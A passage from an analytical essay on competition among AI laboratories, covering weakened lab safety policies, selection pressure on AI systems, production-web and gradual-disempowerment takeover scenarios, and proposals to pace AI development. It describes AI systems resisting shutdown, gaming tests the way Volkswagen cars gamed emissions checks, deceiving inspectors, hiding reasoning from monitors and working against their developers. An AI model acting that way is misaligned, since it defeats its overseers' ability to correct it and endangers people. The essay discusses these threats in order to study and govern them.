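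But the same version lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions would slow a race to the bottom but might not stop it, because if every laboratory promised only to be somewhat safer than the least careful one, that laboratory would still set the standard for all of them.

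Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* also stated in February 2025 that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy in stages. The first version, from 2023, required the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It allowed substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The 2024 version widened the exception so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if any other frontier developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection and so created a serious risk.

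Version 3, from February 2026, dropped the promise to stop regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the world could end up less safe. Under the new wording, if Anthropic is ahead of its rivals, it must "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained". It may resume without that argument if it has used up its lead.

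This is the clearest example so far of elimination by conversion, although only a partial one. A laboratory known for caution weakened its central promise and cited its rivals as the reason. Its conduct has since been stricter than one might expect from the new wording. It restricted Mythos Preview less than two months after the change, and its training delay of at least six weeks is several times its public lead over OpenAI. In August, OpenAI also began to require stronger evidence of alignment throughout training.

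The new policy would have required Anthropic to wait only about a week in November, judging by release dates alone. A duty to delay that ends when a laboratory loses its lead is weakest when several laboratories are close together, as they would be in a lasting balance of power.

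## Would lasting competition weed out the less expansionist AI systems?

If several laboratories stay evenly matched for long enough, people may hand most decisions to AI systems, which would then compete with one another directly. Systems that put all their resources into growth might gradually displace those that also serve other ends, such as the welfare of the people around them. How far this went would depend on how many times their resources doubled while they competed, and on whether systems with other aims could grow just as fast and pursue those aims later.

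### Ten per cent for other things

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagined a population of artificial minds and uploads (computer copies of human brains) that can reproduce by copying themselves. Some spend part of their time on things people value for their own sake, such as friendship, art and games. Others do only what helps them multiply, and under free competition these take over. Art and play might survive as displays that show a mind is in good condition because they take a lot of resources, but tests that need fewer resources could replace them. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton, which would have no rivals, could reliably change the incentives.

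A simple calculation shows how quickly this might happen. Suppose two AI systems start with equal resources. One reinvests everything it produces. The other reinvests 90 per cent and spends the rest on other aims, so it grows at 90 per cent of its rival's rate. The gap between them is then:

Ratio of resources = 2^(0.1 × number of times the faster system has doubled)

| Doublings of the faster system | Ratio of resources | Slower system's share of the total | Slower system's growth since the start |
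|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 per cent | None |
| 10 | 2 | 33 per cent | 512 times |
| 20 | 4 | 20 per cent | About 260,000 times |
| 44 | 21 | 4.5 per cent | About 830 billion times |
| 100 | 1,024 | 0.1 per cent | About 10^27 times |

Humanity uses roughly 20 trillion watts of power. After 44 doublings, it would use the sun's entire output. Any further growth would have to come from greater efficiency or from other stars.

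The slower-growing system becomes far richer than it was, even as its share of total resources shrinks. Its small share puts it in danger if the larger system can use its advantage to attack, or once the two compete for a fixed supply of energy and land, where one can grow only at the other's expense.

Rare expansionists would also need a long time to take over. If they began with a thousandth of all resources, and everyone else reinvested 90 per cent, their resources would have to double about 100 times to match the rest combined. If everyone else reinvested only half, they would have to double about 20 times. So the argument that competition weeds out less expansionist systems is much stronger for systems that give up a lot of growth than for those that give up a little.

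### Which systems get copied

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that selection can favour harmful systems even if none of them wants to expand. Natural selection needs three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

- Variation: individuals differ from one another.
- Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread more than others.

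AI agents meet these conditions without genes, because they differ in their goals and abilities, developers base new versions on old ones, and customers adopt some far more widely than others. Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads a system's own information at others' expense, whatever the system's intentions. For instance, an agent that is hard to switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off.

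One of his examples compares an agent with the rule "don't break the law" and an agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law". The weaker rule leaves the agent more options, so it sometimes produces better results for the company using it. If the weaker rule made an agent 10 per cent more likely to be copied in each generation, and half of all agents had it at the start, 72 per cent would have it after ten generations and 99 per cent after fifty.

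Cooperation also evolves in nature, but Hendrycks doubts that the usual causes of cooperation would protect people. Animals that meet repeatedly may return favours, but only while each has something to offer. Animals also help relatives, but AI systems are more closely related to one another than to us. Groups that cooperate can outcompete groups that don't, but a group of AI systems might do better without human members.

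The argument's weak point is that people still decide which models to copy. This is more like dog breeding than natural selection, and breeders can select for good behaviour. OpenAI did so in September 2026 when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems described as too deceptive. Hendrycks replies that a test selects for the ability to pass it. Volkswagen built cars that recognised emissions tests and ran cleanly only during them, and an AI system might learn to do something similar.

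Selection also needs variety. A million copies of one model are nearly identical, and a few laboratories that train their models in similar ways may not produce much variety. Customers who adapt the models to their own purposes would produce more, as would AI systems that modified themselves. Evolution therefore describes a world with many independent systems better than one with three or four, where bargaining between particular systems would matter more.

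### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells several stories in which humanity dies out although no single person, company or AI system is the cause. One of them goes like this:

1. Researchers publish a way to combine language processing with planning, and competing companies use it to build software that helps managers.
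2. Managers find that the software can do almost all of their work. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces chief executives.
3. Highly automated companies in mining, construction, property and utilities trade more and more with one another and with robotic manufacturers. They come to form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.
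4. The software learns engineering and improves itself. Within a few years most of these companies have replaced all their human workers, with generous retirement packages.
5. Each company aims roughly to maximise production in its sector. The companies pay one another in digital currencies, which regulators cannot follow, and their goods are so cheap that nobody can show in court that consumers have suffered.
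6. People eventually realise that the companies' aims do not include human survival. By then the factories are well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs.
7. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

In another version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but countries with looser rules attract more business, and the stricter ones either relax their rules or lose importance. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it makes little difference who is in front. Correcting one company or AI system would likewise not be enough, so he also wants to reduce the competitive pressure.

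Competition explains the automation in Critch's story better than it explains the deaths. A company whose AI reliably served its shareholders could be just as automated and efficient, but it would have a reason to keep the air breathable for them. In the story, the companies' real objectives are opaque sets of numbers that training has shaped to produce good business results. The story therefore depends on a failure of alignment as well as on competition. Pollution is a partial exception, because a company's owners receive all the profit from it and bear only a small part of the damage. Even companies that served their owners faithfully could together ruin the air if nobody could regulate them.

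### Grow now, spend later

The strongest reply to all three arguments is that a careful system can copy a ruthless one. Christiano made this case in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from game theory, where the second player in some games cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make a harmless extra move and then use that strategy.

Suppose that AI systems with alien goals control 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the other 99 per cent. If people divided into 99 equal groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI systems, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI systems, and people would keep their 99 per cent share. This works if, for every strategy the AI systems could use, a group of people with similar resources could use a comparable one. The influence people gained would also have to be flexible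 enough that they could decide later how to use it.

In the earlier example, the system with other aims could keep its 50 per cent share by reinvesting everything while the competition lasted and turning to those aims afterwards. Even if it gave away a tenth of its resources at the start and reinvested everything from then on, its share would fall only to 47 per cent, however many doublings followed.

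Some spending cannot wait, because people need food and shelter now, but it may do little lasting harm to the system's competitive position. If looking after people took 10 per cent of the system's initial output and the amount never grew, the system's share would again level off at 47 per cent, because the spending would soon be tiny compared with its output. Competition would displace a system that gave people a constant share of a growing economy, but would hardly affect one that kept them at a constant standard of living. People might therefore live comfortably while receiving almost none of the gains, unless the competition ended and the system shared what it had saved.

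### When copying fails

Christiano listed eleven ways the assumption could be wrong. The most obvious is that people may not know how to build AI that is both aligned and competitive. They would also have to solve this problem repeatedly, since each generation of AI may build the next and values could drift.

Engineered diseases can also kill people without harming computers, so people have to spend resources on protection that their rivals don't need. People can be manipulated too, and some goals may be easier to argue for than others. A person who avoided all contact with persuasive AI would be safer but would miss much of what it could offer.

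Other failures come from differences in what the competitors want. A competitor that cares less about avoiding destruction is harder to threaten and can take larger risks. For example, a system that cared only about its expected influence would accept a gamble with an even chance of tripling its influence or destroying the world, because the gamble would raise its expected influence by half. A careful system could copy the gamble only by risking everything it wanted to protect, and if it declined, it could still be destroyed by a rival's attempt. AI systems with alien goals might also find it easier to make deals with one another than with people. Christiano included a more speculative worry, that the possibility of living in a computer simulation might affect some competitors' choices more than others'.

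Finally, people want things other than influence over the distant future. In Christiano's example, AI systems with 1 per cent of resources spend everything on gaining influence, while people spend only a tenth of theirs. The AI systems could then end up with about 10 per cent of the influence instead of 1 per cent. Christiano expected this to be a one-time advantage, which is right if people set aside a fixed part of their wealth for the future and let it grow. If they kept spending a constant share of the returns on other things, the loss would compound as in the table.

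Caution can also limit which strategies a system can copy. An AI system that acts only on plans its users can judge may have to reject a good plan that it cannot explain to them. Other AI systems could help the users judge the plan, but someone has to trust those systems first. Some people may not try to compete at all, or may hand their resources to an unaligned system because it seems useful.

### Mistakes and rogue systems

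One advantage of having many AI systems rather than a single dominant one is that nobody has to get alignment right at the first attempt. If one system turns out badly, its developers can study it and build a better successor. Today's methods developed in roughly this way. Researchers in 2015 could hardly have worked out how to train GPT-4 to behave well, because they had never seen anything like it, but later researchers had years of practice on weaker models.

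Many AI systems together could also keep a few rogue ones in check. Most societies include some violent and dishonest people, and usually cope because law-abiding people outnumber them and support police and courts. AI systems might do the same if most of them were well behaved and attack was not much easier than defence. If one system could release a disease that nobody could stop, the good behaviour of the others would not help.

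Both advantages depend on noticing failures while they can still be corrected. A deceptive system might pass every inspection, and a flaw from shared training methods could affect most of the systems meant to do the policing. AI systems may even exchange parts of themselves, as bacteria exchange genes, which would spread defects as fast as improvements.

Defences that protect people from hostile AI also make it harder for well-behaved systems to remove hostile ones. A world with strong defences might therefore contain a wide range of systems for a very long time, giving selection the variety and time it needs. Containing rogue systems deals with sudden attacks but does much less about a rival that grows faster while staying within the law.

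### Losing influence without a takeover

People could lose control even if every AI system did what it was told. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they need people to function. That dependence weakens as AI replaces human work and thought.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and when Kulveit and colleagues wrote, labour's share of output had been near 60 per cent for over a century. People earn money by working, and companies make what they want to buy. If AI did most of the work, people would lose that income and their influence over what companies make, unless they owned capital or somebody redistributed the profits.

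Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. States that live on oil revenue tend to depend less on their citizens, and a state that taxed AI companies and used automated police might depend on them even less. In culture, an idea that ruins its followers has tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it whatever happened to the people who believed it.

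Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to correct another only shifts the burden. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, for example, people would then rely on a state that no longer needed them. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people are rich but decide less and less, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer secure basic necessities. Relative disempowerment could look like great prosperity for a long time.

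Strategy-stealing is a partial reply to this argument. If AI systems faithfully served their owners, the owners would keep their influence as the economy grew. But most people live mainly from their work, so they could lose influence first, while a small group of owners remained powerful. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that even the owners could keep control, because AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise closely.

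*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, says they assume that technological progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. Progress might be interrupted, however. Households that lost their wages would buy less, which could reduce the revenue that pays for AI, and voters who lost their jobs could elect governments that restricted it. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken such resistance, since companies and countries that keep people in charge would fall behind those that do not. Resistance therefore has the best chance early on, while workers and voters still have leverage.

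### How many doublings, and how quickly?

Takeoff speed has little effect on displacement through growth, because a takeoff may include only a few doublings of the economy. After three doublings, the system that reinvested 90 per cent would still have about 45 per cent of the combined resources. Most of the change would come afterwards, if competition continued. Forty-four doublings would take 176 years if output doubled every four years, 44 years if every year, and less than four years if every month.

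Selection through copying could work much sooner, because software can be copied without building factories. Hendrycks stresses that the number of generations matters, not the number of years. Fifty generations would take more than twelve years if developers replaced their models every three months, but only seven weeks if AI systems replaced themselves daily. A takeoff that looked slow in economic statistics could therefore include a lot of selection.

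Critch thinks the speed of takeoff is not the central issue. In his fastest story, automated organisations that earn money by arranging deals multiply from five on day 30 to dozens by day 60. They work with almost every major company by day 150, and in the second year they begin covering the Earth with factories. The slower versions end the same way. More time would still help regulators and make a sudden takeover by one system less likely, but it would not remove the pressure to automate. In a slow takeoff, more of the remaining danger would probably come from competition among many systems.

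The speed of improvement matters most for a careful system that has to keep up by copying its rivals. Suppose its owners spend a week reviewing each round of improvement. The review adds only 2 per cent to the length of a round that takes a year, but 23 per cent to one that takes a month. With monthly rounds, the system improves at about four-fifths of its rivals' pace, a handicap roughly twice that of the system that gave up a tenth of its output.

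## Can agreements or governments keep several laboratories in contention?

The leading American laboratories now say they want AI to advance more slowly, but no agreement yet requires them to slow down together. A rule that held back only the most capable models would help trailing laboratories catch up. Other rules could preserve the current ranking, and a government that feared a foreign rival might merge its country's laboratories and end the balance of power between them.

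### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

Axios calls the laboratories' situation a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that each of two laboratories values the possible outcomes like this:

| This laboratory's choice | If its rival slows down | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |

Each laboratory gets one point more by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 1 point each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down.

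Verification alone does not solve this problem, as it might in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma between states. A laboratory that could see its rival slowing down would still do better by racing, so it has to lose something by cheating. If a regulator catches a cheat with probability q and imposes a penalty worth F, slowing down is the better choice when

q × F > 1

A penalty of twice the gain from cheating deters laboratories only if the regulator catches more than half of all cheats, whereas a penalty of ten times the gain works if it catches more than a tenth. Laboratories that deal with one another repeatedly can also punish a cheat without a regulator by racing again, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do, but they would still need a way to verify compliance.

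An agreement is harder to make work with more laboratories, because a single one outside it could take the lead while the others waited. A government can bind every company in its territory, which is one reason the laboratories have turned to Washington.

How a laboratory values these outcomes depends partly on how fast it expects AI to improve. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz traces many disagreements about slowing down to different expectations about the speed of progress. A laboratory that expects steady progress may see little danger in racing, while one that expects AI to automate research within months may see more danger but also a larger prize.

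### What the laboratories have asked for

The employees' petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026. It asked only that the US government support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing, which means slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. Because it did not ask anyone to slow down yet, people who thought a slowdown premature could sign it too. The petition had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the programmer Simon Willison later reported 1,324.

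Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces an early count of 546 signatures from Anthropic (about 10 per cent of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (about 3 per cent) and 199 from Google (about 2 per cent). The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the petition. xAI was the only notable absence. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the wording much too soft. He doubted, for example, that the "security measures" it mentions could restrain a self-improving superintelligence.

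Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and argued that the slowdown should begin. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the whole internet. He proposed three steps, which need not happen in order:

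1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step and has begun working with such evaluators. Altman backed the plan within days. But Amodei had also asked for a waiver from antitrust law, so companies could coordinate a slowdown without legal risk, and Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, OpenAI now writes a safety case before any training run it expects to increase capability significantly. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead.

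In the November sequel, which also announced Anthropic's own training delay, Amodei outlined a law with five elements. Together with the passages that Lifland quotes, they amount to this:

- Risk assessment. A company would assess the risks whenever it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
- Testing. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test frontier models.
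- Embedded evaluators. The access that Anthropic now offers voluntarily would become compulsory for every frontier company.
- A speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help to improve later ones would become law, and an agency could make it much longer.
- Pacing. The government could block the training or use of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

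Several of these rules would apply inside the laboratory. A law that covered only public releases would let companies keep racing with unreleased models. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that the proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, describes competition as a source of progress and a protection against concentrated power, and calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. But it proposes "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each limit. Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures and human capabilities improved, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

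In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) considers this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That would be true if each company could raise its own limit whenever it felt ready. But a threshold enforced by a regulator would be a real constraint, and the leading company would reach it first.

### Promises and inspections

The main agreement that laboratories and governments signed together this autumn is much weaker than any of these proposals. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines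 and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

A laboratory can keep these promises and still race, so the Paris Call does little to change the prisoner's dilemma. The alerts could be useful, though, because laboratories train their models in similar ways and an accident at one may be a warning to the others.

A binding slowdown would need inspectors. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which appeared about a week after the petition, suggests four rules that such people could help to enforce:

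| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| A temporary pause | Laboratories use all their compute to serve outside customers |
| Minimum shares of compute | At least 70 per cent goes to customers and 25 per cent to published safety research |
| Older models for research | AI can assist AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier |
| A limit on risk | Outside assessors put each company's existential risk below 1 per cent a month |

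Laboratories could get around these rules. Under the second, for instance, a company could pay an outside customer to generate training data for it. The AI Futures Project would also ban laboratories from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data. It would make them publish their safety research because inspectors could not easily tell it from capabilities work. A laboratory that used its safety allocation to make its models more capable would then use its own resources to produce results it had to share with its competitors.

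Even if a regulator limits the risk each laboratory may run, the total risk can still rise with the number of laboratories. If one laboratory ran a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe every month, the chance of a catastrophe within 18 months would be about 17 per cent. With three such laboratories it would be about 42 per cent, if their risks were independent. To keep the total risk from three laboratories no higher than from one, the regulator would have to cut each one's limit to about a third of a per cent a month.

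The group itself calls 1 per cent a month enormously high. It chose the figure for an example in which a full-speed takeoff has a 75 per cent chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and regulation in the United States alone reduces that chance to around 40 per cent.

### Would a slowdown protect the largest companies?

Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reported for NPR in September that critics say a slowdown could strengthen the frontier laboratories just as smaller companies are trying to catch up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous but does not want him to set the pace, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Companies allowed to agree on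 how fast to improve their products might also find it easier to agree on prices, or on standards that newcomers cannot afford to meet.

These are good reasons to let a public body decide. Amodei's November proposals would do so, and would require any decision to block a model to follow a defined procedure. But passing a law takes time. In September, the lead legislators behind three state AI safety laws asked the laboratories to set up their own pacing framework immediately, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). This would be quicker, but it would let the companies the critics distrust set the pace.

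Whether a slowdown protects the leader also depends on what the rule limits. Suppose again that capability doubles every month, so a leader three months ahead is eight times as capable as its follower. If a rule slowed both to one doubling every six months, the leader would stay eight times as capable, and the follower would need 18 months instead of three to reach the leader's present level. If the rule instead barred anyone from exceeding that level, the follower would catch up in three months.

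Amodei's waiting period is closer to the second kind of rule because it applies to models with significantly greater capabilities. A follower whose new model only matched the leader's old one might not have to wait. Amodei's capability thresholds would also stop the leader first, but a follower would have to meet the same safety requirements when it reached those thresholds, perhaps with much less money.

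Requiring laboratories to devote minimum shares of their compute to customers and safety research would do more to preserve their ranking. If customers got 70 per cent and safety research 25 per cent, each laboratory would have 5 per cent left for capabilities. On Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, that is about 85,000 H100 equivalents for OpenAI and at least 30,000 for xAI, so OpenAI would keep its advantage of nearly three to one. A new laboratory with few customers would struggle to meet the 70 per cent minimum, unless the rule exempted developers well behind the frontier.

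A simple rule helps smaller companies in one way, by treating every company alike. Limits based on risk depend on an assessor's judgement, and the AI Futures Project warns that a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. In August the group considered such limits the best system in principle, but by December it had concluded that they were the wrong method for now and preferred to cap the compute that laboratories use for AI research.

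### Would China take the lead?

If only American laboratories slowed down, Chinese ones might overtake them. The AI Futures Project put the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. Chinese companies make much of their progress by distilling American models and using methods that Americans discovered, so a halt in the United States would slow them too.

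The group adds that China might also choose to slow down, because it has its own reasons to want safe AI. If China did not, the United States could speed up again before it lost the lead. American laboratories cannot yet reliably keep a foreign state from stealing their models, so racing might just give China stronger models to steal. A laboratory that slowed down while it improved its security could end up with a longer lead than one that raced.

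The weakest of these replies is that the United States could speed up in time. The American government would have to notice that China was about to overtake it, and China might keep its best models secret. American laboratories would then need weeks or months to train better models. That delay might be manageable in a slow takeoff, but if AI had begun to double in capability every month, a government that reacted three months late might be unable to close the gap.

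Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how much time safety work needs. Amodei believes that one or two extra years before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk, and that with the right choices people can make it "very small". He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. His plan includes talks with China, but he would keep American export controls on chips in the meantime. Anthropic has similarly argued that democracies have a substantial lead in compute and should not squander it.

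Lifland replies for the AI Futures Project that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is far shorter, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China. The group would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that it was serious, and then negotiate. The United States would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

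If China needs only about a year to catch up, the United States acting alone may not be able to gain even Amodei's one or two years. Export controls could make catching up take longer by limiting China's supply of chips. They could also make an agreement harder, because China might see a slowdown with the controls in place as a way to keep it permanently behind. The two governments have at least begun to talk, and in September they agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

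The AI Futures Project described the agreement it wants in *AI 2040*, a scenario published shortly before the petition. In its "Plan A", the United States and China agree to pace AI before either has serious rules at home. The main features are:

- Engineers modify data centres so that their chips can run existing models but not train new ones.
- Laboratories publish all their AI research. This makes the agreement easier to check and discourages work on capabilities, because nobody can keep the results private.
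- Once the rules are in place, the permitted pace depends on evidence that the next step is safe.
- Under what the group calls mutually assured compute destruction, each side stands to lose its chips if the agreement collapses.

The last feature deals with a danger that the agreement would create. A slowdown could last years or even decades, during which the world would accumulate chips that nobody was using to develop AI. If the agreement then broke down, laboratories could start using them all at once, and a slow takeoff could become a fast one.

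Plan A would also narrow the gap between rival laboratories. A leader could no longer keep its discoveries to itself, which was how Kokotajlo originally expected one project to pull ahead. The remaining differences would come mostly from compute and staff. But inspectors would have to find undeclared chips and satisfy governments that distrust each other. Networks of embedded evaluators might be enough within one country, but the AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement would also need monitoring devices in the hardware.

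### One project or several?

A government could merge its laboratories, which would leave it one project to inspect instead of several and end the race between its own companies. It could also pool their chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together used about 4.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, more than twice as much as any one of them. Under Greenblatt's equation for software progress, a laboratory that got all of this compute without hiring anyone would advance about one and a half times as fast as the largest does now. A merged project could use that speed to race against China, or give up some of it for safety and still keep its lead.

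In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought tentatively argue against merging Western laboratories into a single project. They accept that a merger would reduce racing among Western companies, but a large government project might alarm China and make the international race worse. The effect on security is also unclear, since a single project could spend more on protecting itself but would be a more tempting target. They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power, because no other Western laboratory would compete with the project or offer an alternative to its AI.

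*Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues more generally for decentralisation. If several laboratories survive, customers and government departments can change supplier, and employees who object to how one laboratory behaves can move to another. Regulators can also compare the laboratories with one another. If there were only one project, its managers could say that a precaution was impossible, and nobody outside would have the experience to contradict them.

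Most models of AI races find that developers take more care when there are fewer competitors, which is a reason not to keep several laboratories in contention. A government might get some of that care without putting one organisation in charge by keeping several laboratories and limiting how fast they can all develop AI. The limit would remove much of the reason to skimp on safety, but only while the government could enforce it on all of them.

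So far the US government has left US AI laboratories separate. In the summer of 2026 it held back models from both Anthropic and OpenAI without trying to combine the companies. But neither company was in danger of falling behind a Chinese rival. A government that expected to lose an international race would have a much stronger reason to pool its country's compute. Companies might also merge voluntarily if they expected to lose to a domestic competitor.

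### A scenario with three American companies

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) depicts both kinds of merger in a story set in 2027. A company called OpenBrain leads two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, by about a month, and the leading Chinese company by more than six months.

Elaris is the most careful of the three at first. Its rivals let their models reason in a form that people cannot read, which makes the models more capable but harder to monitor. Elaris keeps its model's reasoning readable and falls further behind, despite having more compute. It switches to unreadable reasoning only after using NeuroMorph's research to check what such a model is doing.

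In October a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's researchers suspect their best model of working against them. Elaris and NeuroMorph were already discussing a merger to beat OpenBrain, and they go ahead because of the news. Elaris absorbs the smaller NeuroMorph, whose shareholders receive 40 per cent of the combined company, and the number of American contenders falls from three to two.

The US government then has Elaris's and OpenBrain's models test each other. The results are ambiguous, but officials judge OpenBrain's model more likely than not to be misaligned, and the President orders the company to shut it down. By November a Chinese model has moved ahead. To concentrate the country's compute, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which gives the government powers over private industry, to sell most of OpenBrain's chips to Elaris. Elaris now spends 20 per cent of its compute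 on alignment and control, and a committee of officials and company leaders makes the most important decisions. Later the United States offers other countries access to 15 per cent of its AI compute if they let American inspectors into their large data centres.

The cautious company therefore wins, even though it had fallen behind in the market because of its caution. It gains first from a merger and then from a government that takes the leader's chips. The leader is nearly eliminated about a month after it seemed to be winning. The balance between American laboratories also ends, because one company now holds most of the compute that was once split among the three.

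This story is not evidence that governments would behave this way. Its author says Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo, who leads the group, found the sequence of events a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he has often seen similar ones in exercises where people act out an AI race. The government in the story also has an unusually convenient choice, because the safer company is large, nearly as advanced as the leader and ready to use the chips. If Elaris had run out of money a year earlier, the President would have had to choose between OpenBrain and falling behind China.
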